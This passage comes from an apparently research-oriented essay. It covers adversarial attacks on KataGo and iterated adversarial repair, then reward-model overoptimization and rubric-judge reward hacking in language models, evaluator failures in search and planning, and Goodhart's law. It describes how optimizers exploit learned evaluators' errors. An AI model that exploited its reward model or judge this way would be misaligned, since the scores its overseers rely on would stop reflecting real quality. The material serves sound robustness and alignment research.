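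| Network | Additional training for the adversary | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Later adversaries needed less training compute, but this doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat, because the second and third adversaries both started from the first and some training runs go better than others. The third adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained for that network. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that training on a small share of ring positions would gradually make attacks require too much compute to be practical. After 1.4 years of such training, the network lost to an adversary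 trained with 9% as much compute, including the adversary's earlier stages.

Pelrine also beat the repaired December 2023 network by hand. In his gift attack on the network without search, he easily got it to offer the stones, but he also had to keep the score close enough for the gift to decide the game. The second ring adversary was the hardest to copy, and he made more than 20 attempts before winning at 512 visits. With the third adversary's larger rings, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. In that game the network could still have saved itself at move 232 by attacking one of the groups around the ring, but it played elsewhere.

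These networks clearly fail by the first standard. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur can find a correct defence almost every time. The player can defend against each ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, and against the gift attack by keeping the two stones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few ring games in their repairs because they also wanted to preserve the program's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method, iterated adversarial training, which alternates between repairing KataGo and attacking it again. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

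In the defence half of each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The games against the adversary supplied about 10% of the new training data, because they provided only the victim's moves, while self-play games provided both players' moves. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often damaged the victim's ordinary play, and with 5% or less the victim learned the defence more slowly. The victim used 300 visits and the adversary 600. Training stopped when the victim's win rate levelled off.

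In the attack half, the adversary trained further against the newly repaired victim, which usually searched very little at first. Training stopped once the adversary was winning most games at a chosen level of search or had used up its allotted compute.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most victim visits during attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
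| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Each repaired victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, and it remained weak with very little search.

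The ninth adversary beat all nine victims, even at 4,096 visits, although the adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 had done poorly against victims with 16 or more visits. Those three had apparently stalled in training, so someone who stopped at one of their rounds might have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

The final adversary won 59% of games against the ninth victim when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had trained against victims using at most 512 visits. No tenth defence followed, so these win rates measure how the last repaired network performs against an attack it has not trained on.

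All nine adversaries captured rings. The first put a small living group inside the ring, the second a very large group, and the seventh and eighth a group involved in repeated captures. The ninth used a small diamond. A human player who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the rest.

The repairs also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the ninth victim rated about 107 Elo points below the unrepaired 2022 network, though still far above any human. Nothing in the rules of Go makes this loss necessary, and part of it may come from the training setup, which left out many of the varied conditions of KataGo's normal self-play.

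### Attacking the final network from a fresh start

The ninth adversary had learned from eight earlier repaired victims, an advantage an outsider would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final victim.

The first adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary. After training with 5% as much compute as the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It had reached 60% at 256 visits after only 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original cyclic adversary did against the unrepaired network.

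This adversary gets the victim to build a ring partly out of bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. It is normally a strong shape, because if the opponent plays on one point of the gap, the player can fill the other and keep the pairs connected. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. The victim connects, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had a single liberty left.

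The second adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and took only 211 GPU-days of additional training. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It opens each game by passing several times. When the adversary plays Black, the victim could respond to the first pass by passing too and win by the komi, but one of KataGo's settings prevented this. With that setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the setting off would have produced another cyclic attack.

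The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that nine rounds of repair helped. The first fresh adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days, longer than the original adversary took to reach a 94% win rate at that visit count against the patched 2022 network. The repaired network also does fairly well against both fresh adversaries by the third standard.

The retrained program does not do well against the ninth adversary, so a weakness remains even at 65,536 visits. A new adversary might also have found this weakness with more training. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to beat victims that used search, so a flat training curve is weak evidence that an attack has reached its limit.

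### Why finding an attack costs more than stopping it

Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and the defences 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. This is mostly because the adversaries trained for 3,587 million steps, 14 times as many as the victims' 256 million. Each adversary step also took about 1.3 times as much compute as a victim step.

The victim has an easier task than the adversary. It already plays Go extremely well, and its opponent repeats much the same trick in every game, so it only has to correct its estimates for one family of positions. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days. The adversary has to find a kind of ring that the repaired network still misjudges, learn to steer the game towards it, and then make the trap work as the victim searches more, which also increases the compute each training game needs.

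The exact ratio depends on the method. Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting against a victim with very little search. The percentages comparing an attack with its victim also depend on what one counts. Tseng and colleagues put the ninth adversary's training at 26% of the victim's, but their total for the victim includes the adversaries used to train it. The figure is about 33% if one counts only the victim's own training, and less than 4% if one counts only the adversary's ninth round.

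A fix took an average of 31 GPU-days, but only after an average of 568 had gone into finding the attack. The defender has to find and remove every weakness, because an attacker needs only one that still works. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that the balance favours attackers, even though fixes take less compute than finding attacks.

Wu explains why there may be so many kinds of ring. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain an eye and how large it is, in whether the group inside is dead, alive or unsettled, and in how many liberties each group has. Six such features with three possibilities each would give 729 combinations. An adversary usually finds one or two combinations that work, and its training does little to reward finding more. If each of the 729 needed its own attack at 568 GPU-days, finding all the attacks would take about 19 times the compute that Tseng and colleagues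 estimate for training the 2022 network.

That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that a repair for one kind of ring does nothing for the others, when some repairs clearly carry over. It still shows why a lasting defence probably needs either attacks that take much less computation to produce or a network that learns more from each attack.

### Other routes

Latent adversarial training reduces the computation needed for attacks by skipping the games. It disturbs the network's internal activations during training and teaches it to give the right output anyway, so nobody has to find a position that causes the error. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied settings in which a program trained for multi-player games fails. MADRID needs no trained adversary and takes far less computation than training one by tree search, but in Go someone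 would still have to show that an opponent can reach those settings by legal play.

Training against a league of opponents directly addresses the lack of variety. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against many past versions of itself and against agents whose only task was to find weaknesses. The nine rounds applied this idea narrowly, with a single attacker that always continued from its predecessor and always captured rings. The gift attack came from a different starting point, which suggests that a league for Go should include attackers that start from different points.

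Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more systematic method. It keeps a population of strategies, works out the best way to mix them, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the new strategy is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next new strategy is scissors. With all three available, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it. A program trained only to beat the latest strategy would cycle through the three forever.

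In Go, training each new strategy would take a lot of computation and might still miss the worst weakness, as Timbers and colleagues' first attack on AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues expect population methods to need more computation than self-play. These methods are attractive because developers would search for weaknesses during training instead of waiting for outsiders to report them.

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, aims directly at an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It changes the learning rule so that self-play settles towards one instead of cycling. The method can handle very large games, since Stratego's game tree is about 10^175 times the size of Go's. But a program can play a large game well and still be exploitable, and KataGo is the clearest example.

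A defender could also keep updating the program while it is under attack. The developers' additions of February 2024 cut one adversary's win rate from 65% to 3% within months, and a program that updated itself during an attack might respond sooner. Attackers would then have to keep adapting to a changing opponent. This could protect a program that people can reach only through a server, if the defender notices the losses. It would not protect KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and train against it privately for as long as they like.

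### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024. KataGo's developers released a larger and stronger kind of network that month, but attacking it would have meant adapting the attack software. The networks have changed considerably since then. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, a very strong large convolutional network from outside contributors joined the self-play run in April 2026. The first official release to support transformers followed in July, and the top-rated network is now a transformer. In September, the developers wrote that training problems were probably holding the transformers back and that they expected further gains.

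None of this is evidence that the new networks resist attack. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays to set up a ring or a gift. The log does not record whether self-play still starts from ring positions. Switching to a transformer does not in itself protect a program, since the separately trained transformer program also lost to a retrained cyclic adversary. But that program was much weaker and had never trained on specially chosen ring positions, so its losses don't establish how the new networks would do.

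No adaptive attack on KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The natural first test would be to train the adversary that beat the May 2024 network further against the current one. The last such attack took 293 GPU-days of additional training, which is well within reach of a research group, though a larger victim network would make each training game require more compute. If that attack failed, a tester would still need adversaries with different starting points, because researchers missed the gift attack while they were looking for attacks based on rings.

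## Measuring the same failure in other learned evaluators

A learned evaluator can fail in the same way without an opponent, when a system's own training or search settles on options that the evaluator overrates. *SeekJudge* (2026) measured this in agents that learn to operate computer programs. A language model judged each attempt, and the agent learned from its verdicts. Fixed rules separately checked whether the agent had completed the task. Over 75 training steps with one judge, the pass rate according to the judge rose by 30.1 percentage points, averaged over three applications, but the pass rate according to the rules rose by only 5.1. With the judge that the paper proposes, the pass rate rose by 13.7 points according to the judge and 9.5 according to the rules.

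Few tasks have rules like these. Nobody can write a rule for recognising a good story or sound medical advice, and paying people to grade every response during training would cost too much. Most measurements therefore use a stand-in for the true answer.

### A large model in place of true preference

Developers often train language models on human preferences. They show people pairs of responses, record which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each response a score, and the developers adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly.

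To measure what happens when this goes too far, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model, the gold model, play the part of the people:

1. The gold model compares pairs of responses, and its choices become training labels.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns to predict those choices.
3. The researchers optimize a language model against the proxy alone.
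4. The gold model scores the responses that result.

The gold model in this study had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A gold model can score many responses cheaply, but it also makes errors. The study therefore measures how far a proxy's scores depart from the gold model's, which may differ from how far they depart from people's judgments.

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To express how far this moves the output away from the original model, Gao and colleagues use the KL divergence. It is the average, over the responses that the optimized system gives, of

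ln(new probability / original probability)

A response that outscores a share u of the others becomes n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. The formula holds for any proxy that doesn't produce ties.

With d = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

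reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how fast quality improves at first, β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement, and the original model scores 0. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the curve's shape.

| Responses compared (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
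| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.61 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the gold score peaks at about 147 responses. By 60,000, a third of the gain is lost, although the proxy score of the chosen response keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its agreement with the data above 1,000 was a real prediction.

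Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Larger language models gained less from the optimization but did not overoptimize the proxy sooner. Gold scores for the models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

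Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not explain why gold scores fell after the peak. Such errors produce selection bias, so the chosen response's gold score is on average lower than its proxy score suggests, but more selection still raises the expected gold score. The proxy's errors must therefore have had some other form. Some may be rare but very large, or the proxy may overrate whole families of responses, much like a blind spot in Go.

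### When quality peaks, and whether better evaluators delay it

A proxy that learns from more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a ceiling on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

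K is the KL that the optimizer may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, the ceiling stops rising because the comparisons contain too little information to support a better choice. If p is 0.01, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 2.3σ to 4.2σ.

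In the experiments, the best gold score over all values of n up to 8,192 grew slowly with M, roughly as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score and ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

Several recent studies have measured the peak in reinforcement learning with rubrics, where a language model checks each response against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model under a weaker judge and a stronger one, with a panel of three frontier models as the reference. On responses from the untrained model, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and the stronger one on 92%.

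The effects of training were hard to predict from those averages. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three reference models rejected. Under the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained under the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained under the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

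*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar peak in medicine on questions unlike those in the model's training. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600 while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within the same 600 steps.

So a better judge can delay the peak, but accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably show which judge is better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges matched the gold model's choices more often at every size. But in training, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak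 in seven of eight matched comparisons.

Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's Elo rating, based on the gold model's choices, fell from a peak of 803 to 501. Learning from the gold labels had raised this judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But a writer trained under the same judge before it had learned from those labels was rated slightly higher at that point, at 542.

Larger judges helped, at least among those that gave only a verdict, and the benefit continued even when the judge was larger than the writer. The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less reliable because they were trained by different methods, and because the gold model also gives only a verdict and so may share errors with the verdict-only judges. A limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

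An accurate judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, and those without it preferred the original. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Optimizing against a proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Optimizing against it does no harm because it ranks every response correctly, even though all its values are wrong. Other proxies can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The usual pattern also does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve above also fits methods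 that train the language model directly on preference data.

### Search guided by step evaluators

Mathematical reasoning is closer to Go, because a search can build a solution step by step and use a learned evaluator to decide which partial solutions to continue. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested two kinds of evaluator in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. One is a value network, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The other predicts whether each step is correct.

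Yu and colleagues' search keeps b partial solutions at a time. It generates eight possible next steps for each, scores all 8b candidates, keeps the best b, and repeats until the solutions are finished. They compared it with repeated sampling, which generates b complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is right.

With one solution, search guided by the step evaluator led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, a set of competition problems, repeated sampling overtook search with the value network at only 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table gives guided search's lead on MATH, in percentage points, for one of the two language models tested.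 In the last column, the training data left out the hardest level.

| Evaluator | Solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value network | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Step evaluator | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step evaluator | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

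Guided search generated eight candidates for every step it kept and still lost, so it would presumably do worse in a comparison at equal computation.

The evaluators caused most of the failures by ranking every promising partial solution so low that the search dropped them all. Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value network to this mistake. In the rest, the language model had not written a usable next step. Giving the evaluator more candidates helped little and sometimes hurt, because although more of the problems then had a good candidate, the evaluator also had more bad ones to overrate.

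Repeated independent attempts can overtake a search guided by an evaluator, as an invented example shows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and at each step the evaluator has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good partial solution. The search then succeeds about 60% of the time. If a single independent attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% with 18 attempts and 81% with 32. Keeping more partial solutions at each step of the search helps little if the evaluator underrates all the good ones for the same reason.

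Choosing partly at random, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring candidates, improved the selections by 1.6 to 11.8 points, which supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues did not test larger evaluators or ones with more training data.

Coverage overstates how well repeated sampling works when nobody can check the answers, because someone still has to pick one of the 32 solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of the chosen answer on 23 problem sets. Best-of-8 sampling, which used the evaluator only to choose among finished solutions, averaged 72.7%. The best tree searches reached 71.2% to 71.9% but wrote far more text, and their difference from best-of-8 could be due to chance. A search that always continued the partial solution with the highest score reached only 46.0%.

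The evaluator's scores were less informative early in a solution. Their correlation with a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search that acts on early scores therefore relies on the evaluator's least informative scores. The Monte Carlo tree search in this study avoided the problem by averaging only the scores of finished solutions.

Guided search can keep a small lead over independent sampling as the budget grows. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) compared the two on 902 problems, using tree search at equal budgets of 8 to 128 attempts. With a learned value network guiding the search and a majority vote picking the answer, search scored 66.5% against 65.5% for independent sampling at 8 attempts, and 67.9% against 66.9% at 128. The paper kept the search setting at 3 in this comparison but went up to 15 elsewhere, so the search may not have relied on the value network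 heavily enough to expose its errors.

### Planning with learned world models

A robot can plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will end well. Errors in the predicted states or in the values assigned to them can lead the planner to choose bad actions.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The world model takes actions in groups of five. One planner chose the five actions separately, executed the single plan with the best predicted score, and solved 52 of 96 tasks. When it had to repeat one action five times instead, it could propose much larger movements, and it solved only 34.

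In the first 24 tasks, 35.4% of the five-action movements in the chosen plans were outside the range of the training data. The median predicted cost was 0.132, but the states that the robot actually reached had a median cost of 0.535, about four times as high. The plans with the largest actions also tended to have the largest prediction errors. The search had found movements that were missing from the training data and whose predicted costs were too low.

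The same change was safe in another planner, which executed an average of its best plans instead of the single best one. Only 0.7% of its movements left the training range, and its predicted and actual costs were nearly equal, at 0.075 and 0.081. It solved 21 of the 24 tasks. Averaging protects the planner from a single overoptimistic estimate, much as it does in KataGo's tree search.

A plan can fail because of how the planner searches, even when the same world model could support a successful plan. In a larger comparison across three models and three tasks, Yin and colleagues kept the search budget the same and changed only how the averaging planner proposed actions. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts.

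Values can be badly inflated too. A planner called TD-MPC2 looks a few steps ahead with its world model and then uses a learned value for everything after that:

plan's value = predicted rewards for H steps + γ^H · V(state after H steps)

where γ discounts later rewards. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared its value network with the average return over 100 real attempts. The overestimate was 15% for a simple one-legged hopper and 231% for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it was 746% on one task and 2,159% on another.

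Lin and colleagues blame a mismatch between the value network, which estimates how well a learned policy would do, and the planner, which chooses the actions that produce the training data. If the planner avoids states that the learned policy would enter, no experience corrects their values. An agent that always went to the state with the highest estimated value would reach the overestimated states, and the lower returns it got there would correct the estimates.

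Value networks can also underestimate good actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value network on the actions of a stronger program and found that it rated them too low. The underestimate was much larger when the network had trained without the planner, probably because its training data contained no play that good.

Values can also be inflated without the planner exploiting the model. In a simulated navigation task, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner predicted a return about 2 to 2.6 points higher than it received. On longer plans, one planner that followed the model's gradients, which might be expected to find more of the model's errors than trying random variations, overestimated slightly more than the rest. A version combined with random sampling did not. The paper attributes most of the excess to the way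 the value network was fitted, which favours high estimates before any planning begins.

In theory, some exploitable error is nearly unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A does better than B according to the model but worse in reality. It proves that on large enough sets of policies, such a pair always exists unless the model ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality or rates them all the same. The reversal may be tiny, though, and a planner may never find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out reversals above a chosen size.

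Learned planners can have the same problem. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner against a frozen world model and reports that the planner can exploit the model's errors. Further training on real experience reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it.

These cases differ from attacks that alter a system's input. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to the images that a world-model agent receives, without changing the environment, the rewards or the model. That agent fails because its input is false, whereas the Push-T planner received correct input and failed through its own errors. The cyclic attack in Go resembles the planner's failure, since KataGo always receives the real board position. As in Go, the results also show that testing with weak attacks makes a system look safe. On Atari games, an automated search for attack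 settings roughly doubled the loss of reward, from 0.497 to 1.034 on a normalised scale.

### How these cases compare with Go

| | Cyclic attack on KataGo | Reward model | Evaluator in mathematical search | World-model planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | An outside adversary | The system's own training or sampling | The system's own search | The system's own planner |
| What the optimizer can use | The network's outputs, and half the moves | A score for each complete response | A score for each partial solution | Predicted states and costs, sometimes gradients |
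| When a true outcome arrives | At the end of the game | Often never | When someone checks the answer | When the robot acts |
| Whether a person can see the error | Yes, even an amateur | Sometimes | Usually, in the final answer | Usually |

The adversary in Go learns from wins and losses rather than from KataGo's value estimates, whereas a language model trained with a reward model learns directly from that model's score. Training therefore reinforces outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. This exploits the reward model's errors without a separate attack, but the process isn't designed to find the worst ones. A reward model that holds up in ordinary training could still have errors that a deliberate search would find.

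A system's own optimizer usually has more control over which states it reaches than the cyclic adversary does. KataGo makes half the moves, so the adversary has to induce it to build a ring. A language model writes the whole response and a planner chooses every action, so neither depends on the evaluator's behavior to reach a state that the evaluator misjudges. Some planners also follow the gradient of the predicted cost, which shows directly how to change a plan to lower that prediction. Wang and colleagues did not give their adversary access to gradients.

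The biggest practical difference between these evaluators is whether people can observe the true outcome. KataGo's developers can tell from each loss that something is wrong, and a robot's failure is visible once it has acted. When a language model trains against a reward model, the only measurement available is the reward model's score, which keeps rising after quality has peaked. Researchers can locate the peak in their experiments by using a gold model or a panel of stronger judges, which are also learned evaluators.

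People can often supply the missing check, but how well they do it depends on the task. Anyone can see that a block is in the wrong place, and an amateur Go player can see that a ring of stones is about to be captured. A long medical answer is harder to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other on such tests, but human graders often disagree.

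## Deciding how far to trust a value estimate under optimization

The failures in Go, language models and robot planning suggest a general argument for distrust:

1. A value function learned from limited data is badly wrong about some states.
2. A strong optimizer can reach some of those states.
3. Among the states it can reach, the optimizer tends to pick ones whose errors count in its favour.
4. Known repairs do not remove the errors at an acceptable cost.

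If all this is true, a very high estimate found by strong optimization is weak evidence that the state is good. Some of the premises are much better supported than others, and the conclusion also depends on how common good states are.

### Large errors exist

A value network for a large problem almost certainly makes some bad errors. KataGo still misjudges a shape that amateurs understand, even though it had billions of training positions and a clear definition of winning. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR AI, states that to its authors' knowledge no learned system doing a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack.

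The essay's main evidence outside Go comes from image recognition. The best classifiers of the time labelled 91.0% of ordinary images correctly. A leading defence could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of images even if an attacker made a tiny change to the pixels. For changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%.

Very small problems are an exception. A program can search tic-tac-toe to the end and play it perfectly, so it needs no learned estimate.

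### Reaching them takes control and information

Lan and colleagues found misjudged positions but could not steer a game into them, while the cyclic adversary can reach the positions it exploits. Whether an optimizer reaches an error therefore depends on what it controls, how much compute it has and what it can learn about the evaluator.

The FAR AI essay rates several uses of a learned evaluator by the system's ability and incentive to exploit it. The ratings are the authors' judgments.

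| Use of the evaluator | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Audit of a trained system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is safer because the system gains nothing from a misleadingly high score, but its performance stays close to that of the people it copies. An audit gives the system no training signal. But if developers adjust the training after every failed audit and try again, they select for systems that pass, and some may pass because the audit is wrong.

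### Selection favours errors that raise the estimate

Selection bias inflates the winning estimate even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. It distinguishes four forms, which tend to appear in this order as optimization gets stronger:

- Regressional: the winning option owes part of its score to luck.
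- Causal: the optimizer changes the measure without changing the thing it was supposed to track.
- Extremal: the optimizer reaches unusual states where the measure and the goal no longer go together.
- Adversarial: another agent, or the system's own optimization, manipulates the measure.

Adversarial failures are hard to observe in mild tests. An opponent may have reason to wait until testing ends, and a system's own optimization must be powerful enough before it produces such failures.

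### Repairs may get better

The claim about repairs is the least secure of the four, because a new method could overturn it. When the cyclic attack was new, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* left open whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many errors that someone could always train another adversary. The gift attack and the nine rounds of repair are evidence for the second. Still, Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program, since each known attack took little compute to stop.

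Repairs can also reduce ordinary accuracy. One image defence in the FAR AI essay correctly classified 74% of ordinary images and only 43% under attack. The essay counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. In 2023 it gave a 20% chance that this would happen before AI transforms society, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. The essay finds some hope in cryptography, where code-breakers kept pace with code-makers for decades. A cipher standard from 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor from 2001 is still believed to be secure in practice.

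### How common are good states?

Suppose a value network wrongly assigns 0.99 to one state in a million, and a search returns a random state from all those valued at 0.99. If 1% of states really are that good, they outnumber the false ones by 10,000 to 1, and the estimate is almost always right. If only one state in a billion is that good, the false ones outnumber the real ones by 1,000 to 1, and the estimate is almost always wrong.

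A high value estimate therefore deserves less trust on hard tasks, where real successes are rare, and less still when the optimizer favours states that the network overrates, as a trained adversary does. But KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary play, because most of the large groups it rates as safe there really are safe.

### Does a planner want to fool itself?

An adversary in Go gains from KataGo's mistakes, but a planner isn't necessarily trying to fool its own evaluator. For example, someone choosing a holiday thinks of a few trips and books the one that seems best. Good photographs may lead them to overrate a trip, but they don't search every possible brochure for the most misleading one.

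According to this objection, the danger comes from making a high evaluation the system's goal, because a plan that fools the evaluator then counts as a success. If the goal were the outcome itself, the same plan would count as a failure, and a system that can reason about its own thinking would also avoid lines of thought likely to mislead it.

The objection is right that the size of the problem depends on how many options the search considers. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the network overestimates the highest-rated of three equally good options by about 0.04 on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 0.24. A planner that considers a few sensible options will therefore overestimate its choice much less than one that searches every option.

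Selecting the highest-scoring options can exploit a model's errors without any intent to do so. The Push-T planner was not designed to exploit its world model, yet it chose plans that performed far worse than predicted. The same problem can arise when developers try to build a system that pursues the right outcome. If they train it with a learned reward model, training favours whatever that model overrates, even if the system does not aim to exploit those errors.

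A defender of the objection can reply that the reward model then only has to be right about behaviour that occurs in training, not about every plan a system could imagine. This is much easier, though it gets harder as training explores more widely.

### Frozen victims and tolerable errors

KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary learned to beat it, but developers can keep correcting a reward model with new human judgments as the language model changes. Exploitation might then do little harm beyond increasing the number of judgments they need.

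*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that this can work as long as people recognise and correct each exploit quickly enough. It also suggests periodically reverting the system to an earlier version and retraining it with the corrected evaluator, which then only has to resist exploits already found. If the retrained system behaves differently from the original, the original may have been exploiting an error.

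Repairs to KataGo increased the compute that some attacks need, so a repaired estimate deserves more trust when the optimizer has little compute. But a system's own training may use much more compute than any outside attacker has.

Some errors do little damage even when an optimizer finds them. In the essay's example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block after seeing certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Anyone who puts up the stickers can waste the passengers' time, but the car still avoids crashes.

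### Limiting how hard the system optimizes

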